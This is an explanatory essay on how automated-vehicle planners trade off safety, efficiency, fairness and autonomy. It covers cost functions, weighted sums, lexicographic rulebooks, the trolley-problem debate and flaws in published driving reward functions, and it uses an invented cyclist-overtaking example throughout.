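# How automated vehicles should weigh safety, efficiency, fairness and autonomy, and why one objective is not enough

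## What value choices does an automated vehicle make in ordinary driving?

An automated vehicle's software does the whole driving task, at least within stated conditions such as a mapped city district or a motorway in dry weather. Engineers and regulators therefore have to decide in advance many things that a human driver decides on the spot, often without noticing, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, how fast to pass a school gate, and when to give way to someone who might be about to cross. Philosophers and engineers have argued about these decisions for more than a decade. Much of their writing concerns crashes that no manoeuvre could prevent, but a growing share looks at ordinary driving, where the software trades one person's safety against another's time even though nobody gets hurt on most trips.

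### How a planner picks a movement

The planner is the software that generates possible movements and picks one. Before it can start, perception software turns measurements from cameras, radar and other sensors into a list of objects, such as a van, a cyclist and a woman on the pavement. Prediction software then estimates where each will be over the next few seconds. The results of both steps are uncertain. Goodall (2014) points out in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that even when the software has correctly identified a pedestrian, it still has to work out whether she is about to step into the road or is just standing beside it.

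The planner next generates candidate trajectories. A trajectory is a planned path together with the speed at each point, so braking gently and braking hard in the same lane are two different trajectories. In *QuAD* (2024), a planner design for automated driving, the candidates extend five seconds ahead and include lane following, lane changes, small sideways nudges around obstacles and hard braking. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026), a general motion-planning paper, describes one of several ways to generate candidates, by making many random variations of a reference plan's control commands and computing where each would lead.

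Then the planner throws candidates out. A hard constraint is a condition that a trajectory must meet to be considered at all, for example that the car never overlaps the predicted position of another road user. The planner ranks whatever survives by a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory one number, lower being better. In symbols:

$$\tau^{*}=\arg\min_{\tau\in S}J(\tau),\qquad S=\{\tau : h(x_\tau(t))\ge 0\ \text{ for all } t\in[0,T]\}$$

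Here $x_\tau(t)$ is the predicted state of the car at time $t$ on trajectory $\tau$, and $h$ is a function that becomes negative when the car violates a safety condition. $S$ is the set of trajectories that stay acceptable throughout the planning period $T$, and $J$ is the cost function. *DrPlanner* (2024) uses a language model to diagnose and repair faulty planners, and works on a road planner of this kind, which selects the feasible sample with the lowest cost. The car drives only the beginning of the selected trajectory before the planner repeats the process with new measurements.

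The constraints and the cost function both contain judgements about acceptable risk, because a moving car cannot guarantee safety. Goodall notes that a passenger car travelling at 100 km/h needs three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer eight, and nobody can predict surrounding traffic reliably for that long. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore expresses the safety requirement as a probability. The vehicle must stay within its safe states with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a "user-specified risk tolerance". Somebody has to choose $\epsilon$, but the formula does not specify whether this user is the passenger, the manufacturer or a regulator. A very small value may leave the planner with no acceptable trajectory except standing still.

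### Four values, and three manoeuvres that trade them

Safety covers both the probability and the severity of harm. A scrape at walking pace and a collision at 60 km/h may be equally likely, but the collision is far more dangerous. Efficiency covers both the passenger's delay and the overall flow of traffic, since one car that is slow to pull out can hold up a junction.

Fairness concerns who bears the risk, which the total number of deaths can hide. Goodall, drawing on the philosopher Patrick Lin, notes that automation could reduce road deaths overall while more cyclists die, and that a society might reject that outcome. Human drivers are a poor model of fairness. Himmelreich (2018), in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, cites research in Portland in which twice as many cars drove past Black pedestrians waiting to cross as past white ones, and the Black pedestrians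 waited a third longer. Engineers who train a planner to imitate human driving risk copying that pattern.

The industry uses "autonomy" to describe the machine, but here it means people's freedom to choose, and the issue is whose choices the vehicle's behaviour respects. A passenger late for a train may prefer brisk driving. A pedestrian may prefer to cross where she likes, and Himmelreich wonders whether automated cars could make it safe to cross anywhere and make crosswalks unnecessary. If pedestrians did cross anywhere, the passenger's car would have to stop more often.

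Quantities that look purely technical, such as the sideways gap between a car and the cyclist it overtakes, can involve trade-offs between these values. If the car moves half a metre further out, the cyclist gains room and anyone coming the other way loses it. Goodall calls crossing the yellow line to give a cyclist space an ethical decision that drivers make all the time, because "any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics". The law doesn't remove the choice. Goodall cites Lin's example of a tree branch lying across a lane. With no oncoming traffic, a reasonable driver crosses the double line to go around it, while a car that strictly follows the rule waits until someone clears the branch.

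Choosing a speed past a parked van is similar, except that the person at risk may not exist. Zheng and colleagues treat a blocked view as a change in what counts as safe: the car handles exactly as before, but the set of permitted states shrinks because someone may be standing in the hidden area. It is hard to decide how far that set should shrink. With firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, and ignoring any delay before the brakes take effect, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 5 metres from 30 km/h. Driving past forty metres of parked vehicles at the lower speed adds about two seconds to the trip. Most people would probably accept that delay to stop nine metres sooner. Yet the same reasoning favours 20 km/h over 30, and then 10 over 20, and Himmelreich observes that any car moving faster than walking pace will be unable to avoid a child who runs out at the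 last moment. Since nobody wants all traffic to move at walking pace, engineers accept some danger to that child whatever speed limit they build in, so that people can get to their destinations.

Even braking, the seemingly safe default when the software is in doubt, can protect some people while putting others at risk. Hard braking for a pedestrian who might step out protects her if she does, but it also jolts the passengers and makes the car behind more likely to hit them. Krügel and Uhl (2024) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that "hitting the brakes" therefore doesn't settle such matters. They showed a representative sample of people in Germany interactive pictures of traffic situations and asked which manoeuvre an automated vehicle should make. The answers differed significantly from what collision avoidance alone would recommend, and participants were willing to accept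 some risk themselves to benefit other road users. They faced no real risk when answering, so they may be less willing in a real car. Still, the result counts against a planner that treats all collisions as equivalent and ignores everything short of a collision.

Unlike one driver who passes cyclists a little too closely, a software setting that does so affects how every car running the software drives. This is what Himmelreich means when he writes that "Algorithms become policy". He adds that small changes in how computers accelerate, corner and brake could have large effects on energy use and pollution when multiplied across a country's cars.

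### Two meanings of "multi-agent"

Papers on automated driving often call a problem "multi-agent", and they mean two different things by it.

More commonly, "agents" means road users who react to one another. When a car edges forward, the driver in the next lane may or may not brake, and each movement changes what the other should do. Zheng and colleagues describe how a planner can handle one such problem of prediction and timing, in which another vehicle may yield or turn across its path. A reactive planner carries on until it detects the turn, then switches to a fallback. A proactive planner prepares one shared opening movement with two continuations, one for proceeding through the junction and one for stopping, and commits to neither until the other driver's behaviour becomes clear. The aim is to stay safe without stopping every time another vehicle might turn.

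The other usage of "multi-agent" refers to stakeholders, meaning people or bodies with a claim on how the vehicle behaves. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way in a simulated case of a car behind a cyclist on a two-way road. The cyclist, the car's occupant (called the driver in the paper) and the road policymaker each have a score between 0 and 1 for how well the car's behaviour fits their reasons. The policymaker's score is 1 while the car keeps to its side of the road and falls exponentially as the car moves further across the centre line. The cyclist's score falls when the car comes closer than a distance she perceives as safe, and falls further if it stays that close for too long. The occupant's score falls with time spent stuck behind the cyclist. Both the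 cyclist and the occupant therefore dislike the car staying behind the bicycle for a long time, the cyclist because it is stressful and the occupant because it is slow.

Even a perfect prediction of where a cyclist will be doesn't determine how much room the vehicle should give her. Prediction also leaves out stakeholders who aren't on the road. A road authority, for example, has a legitimate interest in vehicles keeping to their lanes, but it doesn't appear in any prediction of how traffic will move.

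### The dispute over crash dilemmas

Public debate has mostly started from a much rarer event, a crash in which someone will be hurt whatever the car does. The model for such cases is the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments about why it seems permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but not to kill a healthy patient whose organs would save five others. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) calls a driving case a trolley case if the vehicle has two possible actions and knows the consequences of both, each action distributes benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and neither action satisfies everyone's interests. The Moral Machine, an online survey, presented cases of this type to millions of people.

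Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked with engineers at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research, expected to discuss trolley cases there but found lab meetings devoted to how a car should approach a crosswalk. He came to regard the extreme cases as a distraction. One of his arguments, as Keeling reports it, is that the trolley story is close to incoherent for a car. A car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the dilemma, and one going too fast to avoid it has probably lost the control it needs to choose. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, reaches a similar conclusion from vehicle dynamics. He argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how tyres grip and how little the car would know. If that holds, the standard case doesn't require a theory of whose life to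 spare. The survey evidence also looks fragile, because the outcomes changed when Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, added time pressure and an option beyond the usual two.

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids raised a different objection in 2016, which Nyholm (2023) restates in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. Trolley cases stipulate the outcomes, but people who program cars have to work with probabilities and unknown magnitudes of harm. Trolley cases also set responsibility aside, which is hard to defend in real traffic. Nyholm cites Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm for the idea that someone whose recklessness created a danger may fairly bear more of it than someone who took every precaution.

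Keeling argues that trolley cases are useful even if they never happen. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which informs physicists about real gases, although no gas is ideal, because it isolates how a few properties depend on each other. A dilemma can similarly isolate a morally relevant property. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car could brake and let him hit the crowd, or it could save the crowd by accelerating into him and killing him. If minimising harm were all that mattered, the car would be required to kill him. Most people will think the car is allowed to brake, so something besides the amount of harm matters, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

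He answers the complaint about risk with standard decision theory. Let $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_n$ be the ways the world might be, for instance one in which the pedestrian steps out and one in which she doesn't. A car that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

where $cr$ is the degree of belief in each possibility and $u(x_i)$ is the moral value of what the action would bring about there. Uncertainty enters through $cr$. Trolley cases, Keeling argues, are about $u$, and there is no point in computing expected utility before settling what utility consists of. He does concede that nobody should load trolley verdicts into a car as crash instructions, partly because the car wouldn't know the survival chances that such instructions take as input. Their proper use is to tell engineers and others in the design process which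 considerations count.

This seems right as far as it goes, and the motorcyclist is a good counterexample to any planner that considers only expected harm. But $cr$ and $u$ are less cleanly separated than Keeling's argument requires. Many people would say that a car that passes very close to a cyclist at speed has wronged her even if it never touches her. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to count exposure to danger as part of $u$. But every consequence in a trolley case is certain, so nobody is merely exposed to danger, and the cases can't show whether exposure matters or how much. They also leave out delay. Settling every published trolley case would not tell us how many seconds of a passenger's time a 1% smaller chance of a broken arm is worth, and the planner needs some answer to that on every street.

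Nyholm has settled on a moderate position. He thinks the comparison is useful, at least for showing what it omits, but insufficient on its own. Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, side more firmly with Himmelreich. They note that automated vehicles already drive among humans in cities such as San Francisco and that the vast majority of situations these vehicles meet are mundane. Many are coordination problems, which human drivers handle by flashing their headlights and relying on experience.

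### A car behind a cyclist

An ordinary driving situation, invented along with its numbers, will serve as a running example. An automated car with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow two-way road, and its planner has narrowed its options to three trajectories. The car can stay behind the cyclist (Follow), pass her at once within its lane but very near her (Close), or wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic and cross the centre line to pass with plenty of room (Wide). Each trajectory has two scores from 0 to 10, and lower is better on both.

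| Trajectory | Risk to people outside the car | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0 | 10 |
| Close | 10 | 0 |
| Wide | 6 | 6 |

Wide scores 6 for risk mainly because people coming the other way may appear sooner than the software predicts. Wide's delay comes from the wait.

Three stakeholders rank the options.

| Stakeholder | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | Wide | Follow | Close |
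| Passenger | Close | Wide | Follow |
| Road authority | Follow | Close | Wide |

The cyclist fears the close pass most, but she also dislikes being followed, so she would rather the car passed her with room to spare. The passenger wants the least delay, so the passenger's ranking follows the delay column. The road authority puts lane-keeping first, so it ranks Wide last, and it prefers whichever of the other two trajectories endangers nobody. The cyclist's and the road authority's rankings match neither column, because the scores leave out the discomfort of being followed and the rule about the centre line.

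## Can one cost function hold all the values?

The cyclist, the passenger and the road authority rank Follow, Close and Wide differently, but the car can drive only one of the three. However many values its engineers care about, the planner has to rank the options, or at least choose a best one. The argument for a single objective is that if the planner must trade risk against delay anyway, its engineers might as well write the trade-off down as a number that other people can check.

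### The case for one number

Turning a ranking of fixed options into numbers is easy. The best option gets 1, the next gets 2, and so on. The ranking only has to be free of cycles, since a planner that preferred Wide to Follow, Follow to Close and Close to Wide would have no top choice. On a road, though, outcomes are uncertain, so the planner chooses between gambles, and it is much less obvious that one number per outcome will do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when it will in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The usual modern version of their argument has four conditions:

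- Completeness: given any two gambles, the chooser either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if C is better than B and B is better than A, some mixture of C and A is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, swapping B for A inside a larger gamble improves that gamble.

A chooser who meets all four conditions behaves as if every outcome $x$ had a utility $u(x)$, and always takes a gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the outcome's probability. Keeling uses this sum in his defence of trolley cases. The chooser's preferences determine $u$ except for its zero point and unit.

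The function $u$ can depend on anything about an outcome, including who got hurt, whether they had taken precautions and how late the passenger arrived. So the differences between safety, fairness and freedom don't rule out a single objective. But the conditions assume one chooser with one set of preferences, and the cyclist example has three people or bodies who disagree. John Harsanyi extended the argument to a whole society, but only under further assumptions from social choice theory.

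Governments already make such trades in money when they set road policy. Their agencies use a "value of statistical life", which they derive from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. The US Department of Transportation put it at $11.6 million in 2020, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) cites the $11.6 million figure as one that a planner could use. Transport departments also price travel time when they decide whether a new road is worth building. Suppose an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20. Ten seconds are then worth about 5.6 cents, as much as removing a 1 in 209 million risk of death. A planner that used both prices would accept an added risk to save ten seconds only if the risk was smaller than that.

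Knox and colleagues suggest taking the idea further and expressing every effect of a trip in currency, summed over all stakeholders, so that the planner could add the effects without weights. They were surprised by how many non-financial outcomes already have a price. But some effects are awkward to convert. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and it also uses police and court resources. A passenger may feel afraid when a car brakes later than she would have, even though the car was in control throughout. The prices also act as weights. What people will pay for safety depends partly on what they can afford, so an agency that used each person's own figure would protect rich pedestrians better than poor ones. Using one figure for everyone avoids this, but choosing to do so is also a decision about fairness.

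The remaining argument for a single objective is that people can inspect it. A regulator who has the weights can calculate which trade-offs a planner will make and object to them before the car is on the road. The regulator cannot do this with a human driver's habits, and would find it very hard with a neural network that has learned to imitate them.

### Weights and the cyclist

Most planners that use a single objective use a weighted sum, which multiplies each criterion by a fixed weight and adds the results. Let $w$ be the weight on risk, somewhere between 0 and 1, and $1-w$ the weight on delay. The costs of the three trajectories are then

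$$J(\text{Follow})=10(1-w),\qquad J(\text{Close})=10w,\qquad J(\text{Wide})=6w+6(1-w)=6.$$

Follow has the lowest cost when $w$ is above one half, and Close has the lowest cost when it is below. At one half they tie at 5. Whatever the weight, at least one of them has a cost of 5 or less, so Wide is never chosen. Yet Wide is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other trajectory is at least as good on both criteria and better on one. It is also the cyclist's first choice and the passenger's second.

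A weighted sum never picks Wide because of where Wide sits on a graph with risk on one axis and delay on the other. It lies beyond the straight line from Follow to Close, on the side away from zero. Minimising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight ruler across the graph from zero until it touches an option, and at any permitted angle the ruler touches Follow or Close before Wide. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) mention, as a known weakness, that weighted sums cannot reach the parts of the set of Pareto-optimal options that bend inwards.

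An engineer who tuned $w$ by watching the car would see it stay behind the bicycle indefinitely at 0.51 and squeeze past at 0.49, with no setting in between that produces a compromise. If Wide scored 4.9 on both criteria instead of 6, any weight between 0.49 and 0.51 would select it, but that range is still narrow enough to miss when tuning.

Other formulas do select Wide. Squaring the scores before adding them gives 100 for Follow, 100 for Close and 72 for Wide. Raising them to any power above about 1.36 also selects Wide. So does minimising the worse of the two scores, the simplest case of the weighted Tchebycheff method.

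| Option | Sum with equal weights | Sum of squares | Worse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 5 | 100 | 10 |
| Close | 5 | 100 | 10 |
| Wide | 6 | 72 | 6 |
| Coin toss between Follow and Close | 5 on average | 100 either way | 10 either way |

These formulas have drawbacks. Squaring the scores makes an increase in risk from 6 to 10 count four times as much as an increase from 0 to 4, and somebody has to justify that difference. The result also depends on how the engineers scaled the scores, since a 6 for risk is comparable to a 6 for delay only because they designed the scales that way.

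The last row of the table gives the best defense of the weighted sum. Suppose the car tosses a fair coin and drives Follow on heads and Close on tails. Its expected risk is 5 and its expected delay is 5, which beats Wide on both. If the scores are proportional to expected injuries and expected minutes, a fleet that tossed the coin behind every bicycle would injure fewer people and waste less time than one that always drove Wide. On this view, the weighted sum leaves out no good option, because Wide is a poor compromise.

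The reply works only if the planner averages the scores before squaring them. The coin's expected scores then give 25 + 25 = 50, which is better than Wide's 72. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's formula assigns a utility to each outcome and then averages the utilities. The coin always leads to Follow or Close, and the squares sum to 100 for each, so the coin's average is also 100 and Wide is better. More generally, an agent that maximises expected utility never needs a coin, because a mixture of two options cannot be better than the better of the two.

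People's preferences don't consistently favour either order of calculation. Knox and colleagues compare a ride service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Average progress is the same, but they would much rather have the second service for their own commutes. A cyclist being overtaken, however, may well prefer a moderate risk every time to an even chance of a very close pass. The coin-tossing fleet would also put all of the risk on half of the cyclists, which matters to anyone who cares how risk is shared.

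So in this example, no fixed linear weights on these two scores can select Wide. A single objective can still select it if it is a suitable nonlinear function of the scores, or if it also counts how the car treats each cyclist.

### Can one number express a strict priority?

Some engineers don't want the planner to trade safety for time at all. They would use a lexicographic ordering, which ranks trajectories by the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no function that gives each option a real number can reproduce such an ordering when the criteria can vary continuously.

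Suppose a single cost function could rank trajectories by risk first and use delay only to break ties. For every level of risk, take one trajectory with a short delay and one with a long delay. The function must give them different costs, and these mark out an interval on the number line. The intervals for two different risk levels can't overlap, because every trajectory at the lower level ranks above every trajectory at the higher one. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so each risk level would have a different fraction. But risk can be any real number between 0 and 1, and there are more of those than there are fractions, so no such cost function exists.

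A strict priority also breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition. If arriving safely is better than staying parked, and staying parked is better than crashing, continuity requires some gamble between arriving safely and crashing to be exactly as good as staying parked. No such gamble exists if the probability of a crash has absolute priority, because any chance of a crash, however small, makes setting off worse than staying parked. Since no moving car can guarantee safety, a planner that followed this ordering would never set off.

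The obstacle is less serious in practice than it sounds. Halder and colleagues point out that exact comparison is often silly anyway, because a difference of 0.001 on the first criterion would override a difference of 98 on the second. They therefore sort violations of each rule into a few levels before comparing them. Their example is a car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle with three rules in order of priority: avoid collisions, make progress, stay in the lane. Besides zero for no violation, there is one level for collisions ($c$), six for progress ($g$) and three for lane-keeping ($l$). The cost of a trajectory is

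$$s=32c+4g+l.$$

The worst possible lane violation adds 3, less than one level of progress violation adds. The worst possible progress and lane violations together add 27, less than a collision adds. The best trajectory leaves the lane briefly to get past and scores 5. One that stays in its lane but makes little progress scores 20, and one that collides scores 48.

A single number can therefore express a strict priority once the number of levels is finite. Some information is lost, because two trajectories in the same level count as equal on that rule, and a less important rule may then reverse their order. The priority can also fail if a planner averages this number over uncertain outcomes. A 10% chance of a collision adds 3.2 to the expected cost, while one level of progress is worth 4, so the planner would accept that chance to make more progress. Halder and colleagues don't face this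 problem, because their model treats the result of each trajectory as certain.

Ordinary weights can sometimes reproduce a priority order even when the quantities are continuous. This doesn't contradict Debreu, because a planner only needs to find the right top choice and doesn't need a number for the whole ranking. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, work out when weights can do this. They work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, and their planner puts safety rules first, then legal rules, then comfort. Following that order exactly means solving one optimisation problem per tier and then one for performance, while a weighted sum needs only one in total.

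In their simplest example, the planner picks two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each between 0 and 10, to maximize $2z_1+z_2$. The more important rule is $z_1+z_2\le 8$ and the less important one is $z_1\le 3$. Strict priority gives $z_1=3$ and $z_2=5$. If the planner instead subtracts a penalty proportional to each violation, it can reach the same answer whenever both weights are at least 1, because the penalty for breaking a rule is then at least as large as the gain. In general, as in the cyclist example, a set of weights works if a ruler at the corresponding angle touches the set of achievable results at the point that strict priority would pick.

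This theory covers only convex problems, in which, roughly, any blend of two permitted trajectories is also permitted and its cost is no higher than the same blend of their costs. Choosing between staying behind a bicycle and overtaking it is not a convex problem. Torc's planner instead solves a simplified convex problem near its current trajectory, so the weights affect adjustments to a manoeuvre more than the choice of manoeuvre.

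Squared penalties allow Wide to be chosen in the cyclist example, but with them, no finite weight gives a rule exact priority when that rule limits what the car does. The square of a tiny violation is close to zero, so a larger weight shrinks the violation but never removes it.

Hajieghrary and colleagues also checked how long a valid set of weights lasts. They sampled recorded drives every 2.5 seconds in fourteen kinds of scenario, and no kind had a single set of weights that worked at every sampled moment. In an episode they examined every tenth of a second, only 9 of 82 valid sets were still valid at the next step. In nine of the eleven kinds of scenario for which they could calculate good weights, the weights for the three tiers were nearly equal or about 2 to 1 to 1, far from the common rule of thumb that makes each tier's weight ten times the next.

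In simulated driving, the calculated weights raised the share of legal-rule violations that matched those of the exact method from 23% to 46%. They were not clearly better overall than the rule of thumb, doing better in five comparisons, equally well in two and worse in four. The exact method took a median of 10.85 seconds per step and the weighted sum took 1.14, but the car has only a tenth of a second. Both programs were unoptimised prototypes, so faster code may narrow the gap. Until it does, engineers who want strict priorities from a weighted sum will probably need weights that keep changing as the car drives, which are also harder for a regulator to inspect.

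### What published reward functions implied

Knox and colleagues inspected the reward functions used in reinforcement learning for automated driving. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed. They reviewed 19 research publications, studied ten closely, and had enough information to calculate total rewards for nine.

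Their simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Presumably every stakeholder would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher total reward to the drive that ended in a crash.

A stricter test uses the continuity condition to find the crash rate at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked. If $G$ is the total reward and $p$ the probability of arriving safely, that point satisfies

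$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{arrive})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

With invented rewards of 100 for arriving, −900 for crashing and 0 for staying parked, $p$ is 0.9, or nine safe trips for every crash. If the route is one kilometre long and crashes happen halfway, a car that crashes every 9.5 kilometres scores the same as one that stays parked. Even under the most cautious of the nine published reward functions, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, by a rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, so it would be unfair to judge it by the standards of real roads.

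Nobody had decided that such crash rates were acceptable. Eight research teams described their reward design to Knox and colleagues, and all had adjusted terms or weights until the software drove satisfactorily. Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Explicit weights are supposed to make the design transparent, yet only one of the ten papers studied closely gave a full description of the problem its software was solving.

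Engineers had a practical reason to keep crash penalties light. Software that is penalized heavily for every crash while it still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that engineers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its real value as the driving improves.

Later work has dealt with parts of the problem. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the publications they reviewed added the reward terms together, and that the only method for validating a reward function was the manual one from 2021. The old pattern also persisted in *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024), which gives a reward of 10 for arriving and a penalty of 5 for colliding. If a parked car earns nothing, those two terms alone give driving a higher expected reward than staying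 parked, even for a car that crashes on almost two trips in three. Further rewards for progress and speed increase the difference.

One remedy is to penalise danger before it leads to a crash. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds a risk term based on the positions and movements of nearby vehicles, and treats same-direction, oncoming and crossing traffic separately. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many other terms in use, including penalties for a short time to collision and for jerky movement. But each new term adds another weight and another chance for the software to collect reward without driving well.

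Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, went the other way and cut the reward down to progress along the route. They had found that software trained with a popular summed reward sometimes waited at green traffic lights, because it earned a steady reward for standing correctly at red ones. In their design the reward at each moment is

$$r_t=RC_t\prod p_t-T,$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that moment, each $p_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls when the car does something like speeding, and $T$ is a small penalty at the end of the run. A collision ends the run, so the car loses whatever it could have earned on the rest of the route. With far more training data than earlier work had used, their software scored 64 on a simulated driving benchmark, 42 points above the software trained with the summed reward.

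Multiplying the terms prevents some of the trade-offs that adding them allows, since a car can't make up for speeding by staying well centred in its lane. But the reward still fails the parked-car test, because a car that crashes halfway with no other faults earns 49 points (50 for progress minus a penalty of 1), while a parked car earns 0. The reward gives a car that is going to drive anyway a good reason not to crash, but it doesn't account for when driving is too dangerous to begin. It therefore doesn't yet weigh safety against mobility in the way the argument for a single objective requires.

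### Averages and rare, severe harm

Even with sensible weights, an expected value can hide rare disasters. Suppose one manoeuvre always has a cost of 1, while another has a cost of 0 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and a cost of 1,000 in the remaining case. Both have an expected cost of 1. If the rare outcome really is 1,000 times as bad as the small one, von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument implies that the manoeuvres are equally good, but a planner's cost figures are seldom reliable enough to support that conclusion.

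The figures for severity are often crude. Abouelazm and colleagues note that the simplest safety term gives the same penalty to a slow bump as to hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They describe an alternative in which the penalty is proportional to $v^2+0.5$, where $v$ is the car's speed at impact. If $v$ is in metres per second, a collision at 15 counts almost nine times as much as one at 5. This is better than a flat penalty, but the formula still treats a pedestrian and a wall alike unless engineers add a distinction.

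The risk of rare harms is also hard to estimate. Suppose a planner estimates expected cost by simulating 1,000 possible futures, and a manoeuvre has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone. About 99% of the time, none of the simulated futures includes a death, and the planner acts as if the danger did not exist. In most of the remaining cases, exactly one does, and the planner overestimates the danger a hundredfold. The estimates are right on average over many decisions, but that does little to help the planner make any single decision.

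Engineers can keep severe harm out of the average by capping its probability separately, or they can replace the average with a measure that concentrates on bad outcomes. One such measure is conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst few per cent of cases. For the worst 1%, it is still 1 for the steady manoeuvre above but 100 for the gamble, so the planner chooses the steady manoeuvre. Conditional value at risk is still a single number, but a planner that minimises it no longer satisfies the independence condition, so the theoretical argument for maximising expected utility no longer supports its choices. The planner also needs good estimates of the worst cases, which simulation is most likely to miss.

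## Can ranked rules replace weights?

Setting a weight means deciding how much delay to accept to avoid a given amount of risk. Few engineers or regulators could defend an exact figure, but most would agree that avoiding a collision matters more than staying in lane, and that staying in lane matters more than a smooth ride. A rulebook uses rankings like these to order a set of rules, each with a measure of violation, though it may leave some rules unranked relative to each other. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification Using Rulebooks* (Censi et al., 2019) introduced the idea. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, a co-author, has since extended it to situations where the outcome of a manoeuvre is uncertain.

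### Comparing two trajectories

A rule $r$ gives each trajectory $x$ a number $r(x)\ge 0$, where zero means compliance and larger numbers mean worse violations. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) includes comfort, efficiency and users' preferences as rules, along with law.

The priority order is a preorder, so it is transitive but need not compare every pair of rules. One rule can outrank another, the two can have equal rank, or they can be incomparable because nobody has ranked them against each other.

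Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as trajectory $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which it does better. In symbols, with $r'\succ r$ meaning that $r'$ strictly outranks $r$:

$$x\precsim y\iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y) \text{ there is an } r'\succ r \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y).$$

A car that crosses a lane line to avoid a collision does worse on lane-keeping than a car that stays in its lane and collides, but it does better on collision avoidance, which ranks higher. The car that stays in its lane does no better on any rule ranked above collision avoidance, so crossing the line is strictly better. A trajectory is optimal if no other is strictly better.

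When every rule has its own place in the ranking, this definition gives a lexicographic ordering. When two rules are equal in rank or incomparable, and each of two trajectories does better on one of them, neither trajectory is at least as good as the other. Equal rank is a stronger condition than incomparability, because any rule that outranks one of two equals must outrank both. Engineers can also merge equals into a single rule, for instance by weighting and adding the violations, so Wongpiromsarn treats the ordinary weighted sum as a rulebook in which all rules have equal rank.

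Censi and colleagues proved that this comparison of trajectories is itself a preorder, so it never contains a cycle of strict preferences. It can leave many trajectories unranked, though, and the car can drive only one. Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli later showed that engineers can always complete the order without contradicting any existing preference. Any trajectory that is optimal under the completed order is also optimal under the original one. But completing the order usually rules out some trajectories that were optimal before, and which ones depends on the completion.

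### Rulebooks for the car behind the cyclist

In the cyclist example, Follow scores 0 for risk and 10 for delay, Close scores 10 for risk and 0 for delay, and Wide scores 6 for both. Only Wide crosses the centre line. Different rulebooks rank the three options as follows.

| Rules, highest priority first | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, then delay | Follow | Wide | Close |
| Delay, then risk | Close | Wide | Follow |
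| Risk with a threshold of 7, then delay | Wide | Follow | Close |
| Not crossing the centre line, then risk | Follow | Close | Wide |

A threshold is the level at which a criterion counts as satisfied, so further improvement doesn't count. With a threshold of 7 on risk, Follow and Wide are both acceptable and Close is not. Delay then decides between them, and Wide is selected because it is faster. Any threshold of at least 6 but below 10 gives the same result. A lower threshold selects Follow, and one of 10 or more selects Close. Here the threshold lets engineers select the middle option, Wide, which no fixed weight on the same two scores could do.

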